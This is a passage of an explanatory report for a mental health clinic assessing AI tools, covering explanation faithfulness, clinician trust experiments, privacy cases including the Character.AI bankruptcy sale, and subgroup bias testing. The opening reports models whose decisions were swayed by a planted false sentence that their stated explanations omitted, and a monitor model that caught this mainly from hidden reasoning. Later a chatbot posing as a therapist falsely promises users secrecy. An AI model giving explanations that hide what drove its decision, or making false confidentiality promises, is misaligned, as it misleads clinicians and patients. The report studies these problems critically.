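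Many current models also write out a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning was visible for the two open models in the study, and it mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. A second model that looked for signs of outside influence caught up to 78% of the corrupted decisions when it read this reasoning, but at most 32% when it read the visible answers, with false alarms on 5% of clean decisions. The 78% is somewhat inflated because the researchers wrote the second model's instructions using the same data. The leading companies hide the full reasoning, so a clinic that buys a tool built on their models can usually check only the visible answer.

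A bare assertion is a lot like an old diagnosis that staff have copied from note to note. If a record contains the words "known personality disorder", that label might influence how a tool interprets every new complaint, but the tool might list only the complaints as its reasons. None of these studies tested this with psychiatric records, so how often it happens is unknown.

Models may be getting better at explaining their decisions faithfully. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that earlier research found explanations from models trained to reason step by step more faithful than those from other models, though still far from perfect. Newer models have also replaced the commercial ones tested here. The clinic can test the version for sale by adding a false diagnosis to an invented record. If the advice changes and the explanation doesn't mention the diagnosis, staff should not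 treat that tool's explanations as an account of its decisions.

### An experiment with antidepressants

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps someone decide better. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested this early on in an online experiment with 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021).

Each clinician chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 included a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model, but the researchers had written it themselves to control the errors. Eight of the recommendations were correct and four were wrong. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. A clinician's score for each scenario was the rating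 of the drug they chose.

The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all
- a placebo, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's history
- a heuristic explanation, which gave relevant rules of prescribing, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

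| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Incorrect recommendation, all explanations together | 0.299 |
| Incorrect, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Incorrect, placebo | 0.311 |
| Incorrect, feature-based explanation | 0.262 |
| Incorrect, heuristic explanation | 0.327 |

Correct advice didn't raise scores significantly, but incorrect advice lowered them. Across all scenarios with advice, clinicians averaged 0.356, about the same as without it. They would have scored 0.667 if they had accepted every recommendation. Their confidence hardly changed between conditions, so they apparently didn't notice when the advice had misled them.

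This study's result is a little weaker than the claim people often cite it for, that explanations make bad advice more dangerous. Scores were significantly lower when clinicians received wrong advice with a feature-based explanation than when they received no advice. But they were not significantly lower than with the same wrong advice and no explanation, and the difference between 0.262 with the explanation and 0.298 without it could be chance. The study gives good reason to doubt that an explanation protects clinicians from a wrong recommendation. It provides little evidence about treatment itself, because the patients were invented and the clinicians couldn't ask them anything.

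*When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021), a letter about the experiment, argued that explanations might create new risks and that researchers should examine whether to use them at all. McCradden also questioned what counted as a correct choice. The simulated model predicted whether a patient would stay on a drug, but a clinician also has to consider side effects, the danger of overdose, the patient's wishes and sometimes the price. An explanation that highlights facts about the individual patient may seem to reflect all of clinical judgement when it covers only part of it. McCradden proposed keeping the model's narrow prediction separate from the decision and holding clinicians accountable for helping the patient.

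Clinicians who knew a lot about machine learning followed the advice less often but rated it as more useful. McCradden suggests that they may have given it only the weight it deserved. I find this too hopeful, because in the same data, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to be more confident but scored slightly lower.

### Later experiments on explanations and trust

The closest recent study in mental health care examined trust and did not measure accuracy. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while the psychologists tried a model on made-up patient records. The model used questionnaires to estimate the probability that a patient needed treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists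 liked seeing the evidence for and against each prediction, which resembled their own way of reasoning, and a chart that was wider for less certain predictions. But they trusted the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and wanted continuing data on its performance.

*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* gives a second psychiatric example, in which doctors were comfortable with a decision tool partly because it explained its choices. One said that doctors were "never surprised" by its recommendations. But an explanation matters most when the software and the clinician disagree, so a tool that never surprises anyone offers few chances to see whether its explanations help.

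The larger experiments come from outside psychiatry. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI. The gains from a bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses were small and could have been due to chance.

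Part of the step-by-step form's advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step form. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all the forms were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant effect, though this also removed the cases in which the form could matter most. When the first diagnosis in the list of five was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning. They followed the advice about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

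Two broader reviews also draw mostly on research outside psychiatry. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. Some of those gains came from AI advice and explanations together, so they can't all be attributed to the explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. But explanations sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and clinicians often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A supplier's survey showing that doctors trust its explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations make care safer.

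### Whether accountability requires an explanation

Hildt describes a disagreement over whether AI outputs need to be explained. Some argue that responsible use requires explanations, because people can't make an informed decision, or answer for it, based on an output they don't understand. Others doubt that explanations are needed for good decisions or for trust, and would put more weight on testing a tool and disclosing its limits.

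The best argument for explanation is that a test result for a group can't show whether a decision about one person is sound. Staff at the invented clinic know that about 15% of the 806 people on its list will come to serious harm. They can't tell from that figure that one woman is on the list because a clerk filed another patient's overdose in her record. To find the mistake, someone has to see what her score was based on.

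Hildt adds an example from Copenhagen, where software analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, though, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't identify significantly more cases than those who worked without them. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, which may be why dispatchers ignored them. Poor training or frequent false alarms could also explain this, but nobody has investigated the cause.

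The best argument on the other side is that explanations also need testing and often fail. An attribution only approximates the model, the reasons a language model gives may omit what determined its answer, and both can persuade people to accept wrong advice. A trial directly measures whether patients do better. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of how it works, because trials showed that it was effective. Insisting on a readable model could also mean missing more patients who will come to harm. If the readable model flagged only 50% of the clinic's 200 such patients, and the complex model flagged 60%, the readable model would miss 20 more people.

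On safety, the case for putting validation ahead of explanation is stronger, because the experiments don't show that explanations reliably help clinicians catch wrong advice. Good explanations can't make up for missing validation. Those who call for explanations are right that validation alone gives a patient no way to challenge a decision, but a patient can challenge one without a full account of the model. The patient needs to see which entries in the record the model used, and to have mistakes corrected and the score recalculated. A clinician should then reconsider the decision and give their own reasons.

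How much explanation to demand depends on how the score will be used. If it only prompts a nurse to phone the patient, an error does little harm, so an attribution with a known error rate is probably enough. For detention or forced treatment, the clinician should be able to justify the decision without mentioning the score.

### What to ask a supplier for

Buyers can use validation results and disclosed limits only if they can see them, and suppliers often publish little. A 2021 investigation by the news outlet STAT found that only 7 of 161 AI medical devices recently cleared in the US came with a racial breakdown of their training data. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, cite this figure and propose a standard label for mental health tools, somewhat like the one on packaged food. The right-hand column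 below, which is not part of the label, adds a follow-up question for the invented clinic.

| Section of the label | Some of its fields | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Key identifying information | Developer, version and date, contact, medical device status, cost | Which version did you test? |
| Intended use | Purpose, professional supervision, suitability for serious mental illness and for children | Did the tests include patients like ours? |
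| Warnings | Use in a crisis, dangerous outputs, fallback resources | What happens on a Sunday night? |
| Risks and limitations | Performance, differences between groups, known harms, gaps in the data | What are the sensitivity and specificity at our threshold? |
| Model information | Type of model, training data, interpretability methods and their limits | How well does a simple model do on the same data? |
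| Clinical evidence | Research basis, clinical testing, study methods | How do clinicians perform when the tool is wrong? |
| Accessibility and usability | Culture, eyesight, cognition, digital skills, internet access | Have patients tried it without help? |
| Privacy and security | Collection, storage, sharing, deletion, clinician control | Can a patient see and correct the entries behind a score? |

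The label's main layer is meant to be readable by an 11- or 12-year-old, and a second layer gives clinicians technical details, such as the model's design and the methods of its clinical studies.

A seven-person team from an American Psychiatric Association committee developed the label. The team had expertise in psychiatry, law, public health, engineering and sociology, and drew on research into risk communication and existing rules for AI. They revised the label after presentations to psychiatrists and the association's ethics committee. They also ran an exploratory survey at a webinar, with questions such as whether clinicians would know where to send a patient who wanted more information. The answers may show demand for a label, but they don't show whether anyone understands this one. Moon and colleagues have not formally tested it with users, and they say that patients, carers and developers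 still need to be consulted.

Model cards, another form of documentation, describe a model's characteristics, uses and limits, and are already common across the AI industry. Duke University has a "Model Facts" label for clinicians, and the Coalition for Health AI has a more technical one. Moon and colleagues consider both labels too full of jargon and complex metrics for most clinicians and patients. A buyer can reasonably accept any of these formats if the answers are specific, but should also ask for the underlying test reports, because developers fill in the proposed label voluntarily and nobody has yet decided who would verify it.

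The proposed label has fields for how a company handles complaints and whether users can correct their data, but none for disputing a particular score. The director can check whether a score can be challenged at the sales demonstration. She could enter an invented patient whose accidental overdose is recorded as a suicide attempt, and ask the supplier to show why that patient is on the list. She could then correct the entry and see whether the score changes, how long it takes, and whether the next clinician who opens the file can still see the old score.

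## Protecting what people disclose

Articles about therapy chatbots mention privacy more often than any other concern, partly because it applies to any tool that handles a patient's words or data. A stranger could read a patient's conversations with a chatbot even if it gave excellent advice, treated every group equally and explained itself clearly. A better chatbot may increase the risk, because people confide more in something they trust. Rahsepar Meadi cites writers who expect some users to open up more to a chatbot than to a therapist because it feels anonymous, which would mean that chatbots collect the information people most want to hide.

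### What people reveal without saying it

Suppose a patient of the invented clinic types this message to a chatbot: "I stopped the lithium two weeks ago and feel great, but my wife mustn't know." Lithium is a common treatment for bipolar disorder, so anyone who reads the message can guess the diagnosis. The message also reveals a secret in the patient's marriage, though the wife has never used the chatbot.

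The software could infer more. The hour suggests the patient is sleeping badly, and the phone's motion sensor could confirm it. Poor sleep and the stopped medication together might indicate the start of a manic episode. If the patient had spoken instead of typing, unusually fast speech would be further evidence. Rahsepar Meadi notes that chatbot apps can also collect location, browser history and screen time. People who choose what to tell a chatbot still can't withhold inferences they don't know about. The inference may also be wrong, and an employer who hears about it may act before a psychiatrist has given an opinion.

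People whose disclosures are exposed can lose their insurance, and their work and friendships can suffer. Criminals can also demand money to keep quiet. A history of self-harm can't be replaced after a leak the way a stolen card number can. Patients may also tell their next therapist less, though most of the articles that raise this possibility don't measure how often it happens.

### The route of one message

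The table follows the patient's message through a typical US service, comparing a chatbot supplied by the clinic with a consumer app the patient downloaded. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds most health care providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly.

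| Where the message goes | Who can read it | Rule for the clinic's chatbot | Rule for a consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's phone | Anyone who can unlock it or see its notifications | No health privacy law | No health privacy law |
| App company | Engineers, support staff, perhaps advertisers with trackers in the app | HIPAA, through a contract with the clinic | The company's privacy policy, which the FTC can enforce, and some state laws |
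| Model provider | Staff with access to its systems | HIPAA, through a further contract | The provider's terms with the app company |
| Logs and backups | System administrators, and any intruder | HIPAA's security rules | FTC action against poor security |
| Human reviewers | Safety staff or outside contractors | HIPAA, which limits access to what the task requires | The privacy policy |
| Training data | Developers, and later users if the model repeats it | Usually the patient's authorisation or removal of identifiers | The privacy policy, sometimes with an opt-out |
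| Court | Judge, lawyers and the opposing side | HIPAA's conditions for disclosure, perhaps also therapist–patient privilege | Ordinary rules of evidence |
| Buyer of the company | The new owner and its staff | HIPAA and the clinic's contract | The privacy policy and, in a bankruptcy, the court |

The message can be in several of these places at once, so deleting it in the app may leave copies in a log or a backup. Its use in training is the hardest to undo. Even if a developer deletes the message from the training data, removing its influence from a finished model may require training the model again.

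Courts can also order companies to keep chats that users have deleted. A US judge ordered OpenAI to do this in 2025 because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case that did not involve those users. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1996, US federal courts have protected confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist from use as evidence, but no settled rule extends this protection to conversations with a consumer chatbot.

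Users can rarely trace this route from a privacy policy. *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* (Deveci and Ekmekci, 2026) examined Wysa, Youper, Amaha and Yuna. All four providers disclosed that they might share data with third parties, but did not consistently say who would receive it or when. On standards for storing data, the entry for Wysa is "Amazon Web Services", which is a hosting company, not a privacy standard. Amaha described the data only as "protected", and the entry for Youper is blank. Yet Deveci and Ekmekci rated all four policies easy to understand. Even a clearly written policy may not list every company that receives the text, so a buyer should ask for that list.

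### Health privacy law and consumer apps

In the United States, the same disclosure can be a protected health record or ordinary customer data, depending on who receives it. Rahsepar Meadi cites Gamble's observation that US law treats chatbots as neither mental health providers nor medical devices, so conversations with them aren't legally confidential. However, the FTC requires many health apps to notify users when their data is breached, including when the apps share that data without permission, and a 2023 Washington state law covers health data outside HIPAA. Even so, protection still depends heavily on what a company promises in its own policy.

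The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both clinics and consumer apps. It treats health data as a special category, which a company may use only on limited grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, which would probably cover many of the inferences in the example. People can also ask for a copy of their data or, with some exceptions, ask for it to be deleted.

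The gap in Europe is narrower and lies mainly in professional secrecy and enforcement. National secrecy laws bind psychotherapists but generally not an app company's engineers. Regulators can act against foreign companies, but often do so late. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the US developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, years after the app became popular.

### Companies that shared the data themselves

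BetterHelp is an online service that matches customers with human counsellors. Its sign-up questionnaire asked whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts, and the company promised to use the answers only for limited purposes such as counselling. According to the FTC, it then gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. Like the other best-documented US cases of misused mental health data, this one involved neither hackers nor AI.

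In one campaign, BetterHelp gave its customers' email addresses to Facebook and disclosed that they had previously been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them advertisements. This helped bring in tens of thousands of paying customers. BetterHelp set no limits on what the recipients could do with the data, and Facebook could use it for its own research and product development.

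The FTC's final order in 2023 required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The order also required BetterHelp to tell recipients to delete the data, though this can't undo the use they have already made of it. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that BetterHelp settled without having to admit wrongdoing.

Cerebral, an online provider of psychiatric care, put tracking tools on its website and apps. The FTC alleges that these tools sent the names, prescription histories, insurance details and other data of nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. According to MediaPost, the complaint puts the number of recipients at 20 or more. Healthcare Dive reports that Cerebral is also accused of failing to stop former employees from opening patient records. Bloomberg Law's *Cerebral Telehealth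 to Pay $7 Million Fine Over Patient Privacy* (2024) adds that Cerebral mailed 6,000 patients postcards, without envelopes, that linked the patients to medical diagnoses.

Cerebral disclosed in 2023 that the trackers had caused a data breach under HIPAA. The data therefore leaked even though HIPAA, the stricter law, applied. For the clinic's director, a supplier's statement that it "complies with HIPAA" is less useful than a technical test of what the app sends, and to whom, when a patient signs up.

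### A stolen archive in Finland

Vastaamo, a private company, ran psychotherapy centres across Finland. In 2018 a hacker stole its patient database, which held records of about 33,000 people. Most patients learned of the theft only in October 2020, when the hacker demanded a ransom from the company and began to publish therapy notes online. He then emailed patients and asked each for €200 in bitcoin, or €500 if they did not pay within a day.

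Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo €608,000 in 2021 for failing to secure the records and to report the breach in time. By then the company was bankrupt. In 2024 a district court sentenced the hacker to more than six years in prison.

The GDPR and professional secrecy covered what these patients told human therapists at a licensed provider, but the database of notes was the weak point. A chatbot's records are a larger target because the software stores every word, while a therapist may write half a page after a session.

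### Conversations for sale

On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, some of which pose as therapists. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) it offered all or nearly all of its assets for sale or licence. These include an archive of private conversations, because the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

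Character.AI's chatbots had promised users secrecy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The company's policy allowed it to transfer personal data if someone bought the business. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called this policy "ambiguous". The company had updated the policy on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer.

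Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on 13 November, made the first bid for Character.AI. Its $10 million offer depended on a court order transferring users' chats without their further consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports that the archive covers more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could have resold the data.

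Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) insists that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or associated data of under-18s will transfer. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund.

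The sale still needs the court's approval. The hearing is on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. The court also has advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman, the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson. Nguyen (2026) announced her selection in *Keeping Kids Safe* on behalf of Oregon's Department of Justice.

Excluding minors' accounts from the sale addresses one of the strongest objections, but only for minors who gave their real age. The buyer is also getting the AI models, and deleting an account doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built those models and whether the company had a right to the data. The company's announcement mentions the buyer's commitment to high privacy standards, but it mentions no duty to honour deletion requests and no limit on resale.

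The company has a point about continuity, since deleting everything would also remove conversations that some users want to keep. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. An opt-in would let those users keep their history without transferring everyone else's. It would probably also lower the sale price, because many users would never reply.

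The invented clinic can avoid this dispute if its contract requires the supplier to return the conversations to the clinic and delete its own copies if the supplier is sold or goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy can make that requirement hard to enforce, so it's safer if the supplier holds little data to begin with.

### What each protection prevents

| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
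|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Any later exposure of data that nobody collected | The chatbot has less context, and developers have less data for finding errors |
| Short retention | Exposure of old conversations | Less evidence after a death or complaint, and some clinical records must stay for years |
| Processing on the phone | Reading by the app company, the model provider or a buyer | Often a weaker model, and no protection from someone who can unlock the phone |
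| De-identification | Easy recognition by name or address | Loss of useful detail, while the remaining text may still identify the person |
| Ban on training use | Reuse in later models | Less material for improving the tool, and no effect on logs or staff access |
| Access logs | Undetected snooping by staff | Someone has to check them, and they can't reverse a disclosure |

Collecting less data gives the broadest protection, because it reduces what can be disclosed at every later point on the message's route. If BetterHelp had not asked users a question, it could not have sent their answers to Facebook. Deleting conversations sooner would have helped Character.AI's users more, because their old conversations became part of a bankruptcy estate. Access logs might have helped Cerebral detect access by former employees, but not necessarily the app's trackers, which sent data out as part of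 its normal operation.

De-identification is the protection most likely to be weaker than expected in this field. Software can remove names, dates and telephone numbers from a table fairly reliably, but in a conversation, the details of a person's story can still identify them. Suppose that 2% of the clinic's 10,000 patients take lithium, that 2% of those have twins, and that 5% of those work nights. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of patients who fit all three is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.2. A transcript that mentions all three therefore probably describes only one patient, and a colleague might recognise her at once. Saubestre likewise notes that detailed chats over several months can identify people even without their names.

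A ban on training AI models with what people disclose is worth having, but suppliers may advertise it as if it fully protected privacy. A company can follow the ban and still store every message for ten years.

### Oversight needs a reader

Many of these protections conflict with human oversight, because a person who checks conversations has to read some of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (Maas, Franssen and colleagues, 2025) reports on two focus groups with 22 clinical and AI professionals. Participants proposed a human in the loop 11 times and raised data sharing as a concern five times. Both positions are reasonable, but a service can't maximise oversight and privacy at the same time. A chatbot that ran entirely on the patient's phone and sent nothing out would keep strangers from reading the message about lithium, but it would also prevent a nurse from responding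 to it.

How much privacy users lose depends heavily on false alarms. About three of the clinic's 2,000 chatbot users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If a filter catches all three and wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,997, or about 40 people, staff would open 43 people's conversations a week to find those three. That is about 2,080 false alarms a year, or slightly more than one per user. Reading every conversation would be far more intrusive, but even a good filter exposes many people who are in no danger.

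Monitoring also creates new sensitive data. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the information attached to Character.AI chats includes the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. A score meant to protect someone can end up in an auction, and it may be more damaging than the conversation because a stranger can sort a list by score without reading the chats.

The clinic can limit the intrusion without giving up oversight. A nurse could see only the flagged passage and a few messages around it, and open the rest only after recording a reason. The supplier could delete unflagged conversations after 30 days and keep flagged ones longer, in case someone needs to investigate a death. To consent, patients have to know about this before they start, and some will say less as a result. Patients would speak more frankly if they didn't know someone might read their conversations,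 but hiding this would repeat the false promise of Character.AI's "therapist".

Reading patients' messages is also hard to justify if nobody can act on them. At the invented clinic, a message flagged on Friday night would wait until Monday. The patient would lose as much privacy as with a round-the-clock service but get much less protection.

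## Testing whether a tool serves some groups worse

A nurse can follow up only the patients a tool flags. If the tool mostly overlooks people from one group, such as women or speakers of a minority language, those people give up their privacy for little benefit. Overall accuracy can hide this because the largest group dominates the average. Results therefore have to be calculated separately for each group, but Morgado (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* that researchers rarely plan or report such an analysis.

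### How bias gets in

Some groups are nearly absent from the data developers use to build and test their models. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* examined two existing models in a group of patients that was 94% American Indian or Alaska Native. The validation sample for one model, from Vanderbilt University, included 77,973 patients, none of them recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native. In the other model's sample, American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for 1.1% of 3.4 million visits.

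People can also be included in the data but have incomplete records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes asthma models that made more errors for the poorest children, partly because 41% of them lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. The same could easily happen in psychiatry. Someone who can't afford appointments receives few diagnoses, so a model may give them a low risk score.

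Records also contain the opinions of the staff who wrote them. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* summarises research by Sun and colleagues in which Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having a negative description in their notes. A tool that uses these notes can pass those descriptions on to the next clinician.

A tool can also serve some groups worse because of the outcome its developer chose to predict. In general medicine, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a US program used the cost of care to estimate how ill people were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. In suicide prevention, a model that predicts deaths will tend to flag men, who die by suicide about four times as often as women in the US, while one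 that predicts attempts may flag more women. Death records also appear to miss some suicides among Black people. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes research on violent deaths, including some of undetermined intent, in which software became much better at recognising suicides among Black people when researchers used race-specific accounts of the deaths.

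Language and culture affect what the data mean. Morgado points out that the same pattern of movement can reflect different mental states depending on someone's job or culture. A monitoring tool developed on students might classify a night-shift cleaner who sleeps all day as depressed. A chatbot's crisis filter may miss a person who describes despair as a weight on the chest.

### Three measures and a worked example

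Three measures cover most of what a buyer needs:

- Subgroup sensitivity is the share of true cases in one group that the tool flags.
- Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives 200 people in a group a 10% risk, about 20 of them should come to harm.
- The disparate impact ratio is the rate at which one group gets the favourable result, divided by the rate for a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means that the rates are equal.

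People often judge the ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from US law on employment discrimination. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes it as a screening test that flags a ratio outside roughly 0.80 to 1.25. The rule is a prompt to investigate and has no special medical meaning.

Suppose the invented clinic's director tests the suicide-risk model on six months of past records before anyone relies on it. During those six months, 100 of the 10,000 patients needed hospital treatment for self-harm or a suicide attempt. Group A could be speakers of the majority language and group B everyone else.

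| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Came to harm | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Flagged | 600 | 90 | 690 |
| Flagged and came to harm | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Share of patients flagged | 7.5% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| Share of flagged patients who came to harm | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The overall sensitivity of 46% is below the 60% the clinic had hoped for, and sensitivity is lower in group B (30%) than in group A (50%). If being flagged counts as favourable because it leads to a phone call, the disparate impact ratio is 4.5 divided by 7.5, or 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. To check calibration, the clinic adds up the predicted risks in each group and compares each total with the actual number of cases. If the totals are 80 expected cases in group A and 12 in group B, the model is about right for group A and predicts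 40% too few cases in group B.

However, the supplier could truthfully advertise the last row of the table, where a flag means exactly the same for both groups. That row leaves out the 14 people in group B whom the model missed.

With only 20 cases in group B, the gap could still be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is about 39% to 61% for group A's sensitivity and 15% to 52% for group B's. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the groups fare equally well. The interval for the difference itself runs from about 4 points in group B's favour to 39 points in group A's, so the clinic can't rule out either equal performance or a very serious gap.

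The easiest next step is to use older records. Eighteen months of data would contain about 60 cases in group B and 240 in group A. If the sensitivities stayed at 30% and 50%, the interval for the difference would narrow to roughly 6 to 32 points, and the clinic could conclude that the gap was real. It could also combine its counts with those of other clinics that use the model, and ask the supplier for the number of cases behind each subgroup result.

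Meanwhile, a clinician should read the files of the 14 missed patients. If most of them had described suicidal thoughts through an interpreter and the model ignored interpreters' notes, the clinic would have found a fault it could fix without waiting for more data. If the clinic starts using the model, staff shouldn't take a patient's absence from the list as reassurance, particularly in group B. Lowering the threshold would catch more people but also give the nurse more false alarms.

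### A sedative model in Utrecht

Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, calculated the disparate impact ratio for a model trained on psychiatric records. They used 3,192 admissions to the University Medical Center Utrecht lasting at least 14 days. The model used information from the first 14 days to predict whether a patient would receive benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, during the rest of the stay. The ratio for women compared with men was 0.793.

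The team then tried reweighing, which changes how much each record counts in training. Suppose 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women received the drug. If sex made no difference, 60 in each group would have received it. Each woman who received it therefore counts as 60/50, or 1.2 records, and each man who received it as 60/70, or about 0.86. Patients who didn't receive it get corresponding weights, so that sex and prescribing are unrelated in the training data.

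In Utrecht, reweighing raised the ratio to 0.869 and barely lowered balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.834 to 0.830. Another method, which penalised the model during training for relying on gender, raised the ratio to 0.886 but lowered balanced accuracy to 0.793. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, also reduced bias in models for four study populations. Developers can therefore reduce bias with little loss of accuracy, at least by the measure of bias they chose to correct.

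The Utrecht ratio is hard to interpret, though, because Mosteiro and colleagues don't state which prediction counts as favourable. A benzodiazepine can relieve severe anxiety or lead to dependence, so either prediction could be the favourable one, and readers can't tell from the ratio whether the model predicted the drug more often for women or for men. The ratio also varied by about 0.07 between the five rounds of testing, so treating 0.793 as a failure and 0.80 as a pass is arbitrary. The model's sensitivity for women and men differed by only about 4 or 5 percentage points, so a buyer who had asked about sensitivity alone might have seen no problem.

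Reweighing makes most sense when group membership shouldn't affect the outcome, and Mosteiro and colleagues take that view of gender and benzodiazepines. But suicide risk differs between men and women, and training a model as if it were the same could make the model miss more of the men who will die by suicide.

### Suicide-risk models by race and sex

Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that two models predicted suicide well in the general population but less accurately for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native people. This result from a large health system is worrying, but later studies show that the size of such gaps is hard to measure.

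Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, analysed 755,322 outpatient visits in a Massachusetts health system. Patients attempted suicide within 90 days of 1,141 of these visits. Some of the models had a sensitivity of 0% for Black patients. But the primary care test data included only one Black patient who attempted suicide, so sensitivity in that group could only be 0% or 100%. The data from mental health clinics included 12 such patients.

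Josselyn and colleagues also compared how often the models flagged each racial group, and in three of four tests the ratio was below 0.60. This comparison counts everyone the models flagged, so it depends less on a few attempts. It can't show on its own whether the models were wrong, because the groups may have had different risks.

In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, performance also varied by race, Hispanic ethnicity and sex, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped and some were very wide. Together, these studies justify suspicion of any suicide-risk model that nobody has tested by race, but they don't support a precise estimate of how much worse such models are for Black patients.

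A model can also perform poorly across a whole clinic's patients. Josselyn and colleagues took a published model, developed in seven other health systems, and applied it unchanged to visits to their mental health clinics. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen visit followed by an attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen visit that wasn't, was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. A model of the same type trained on local data reached 0.92, though this may be too high because the team split the data by visit, so the same patient could appear in both training and testing. The published model's AUC of 0.65 is reason enough for a clinic to test a model on its own patients.

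Some of the evidence on sex comes from *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, in which 92% of patients were male. One model that relied on administrative records had an AUC of 0.566 for men and 0.494 for women, so it was no better than guessing for women. Adding information on patients' social circumstances and behaviour raised these figures to 0.592 and 0.525. Women gained slightly more, but the model remained poor for both groups. Collecting this extra information also conflicts with the best protection for privacy, which is to collect less.

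### The revision of REACH VET

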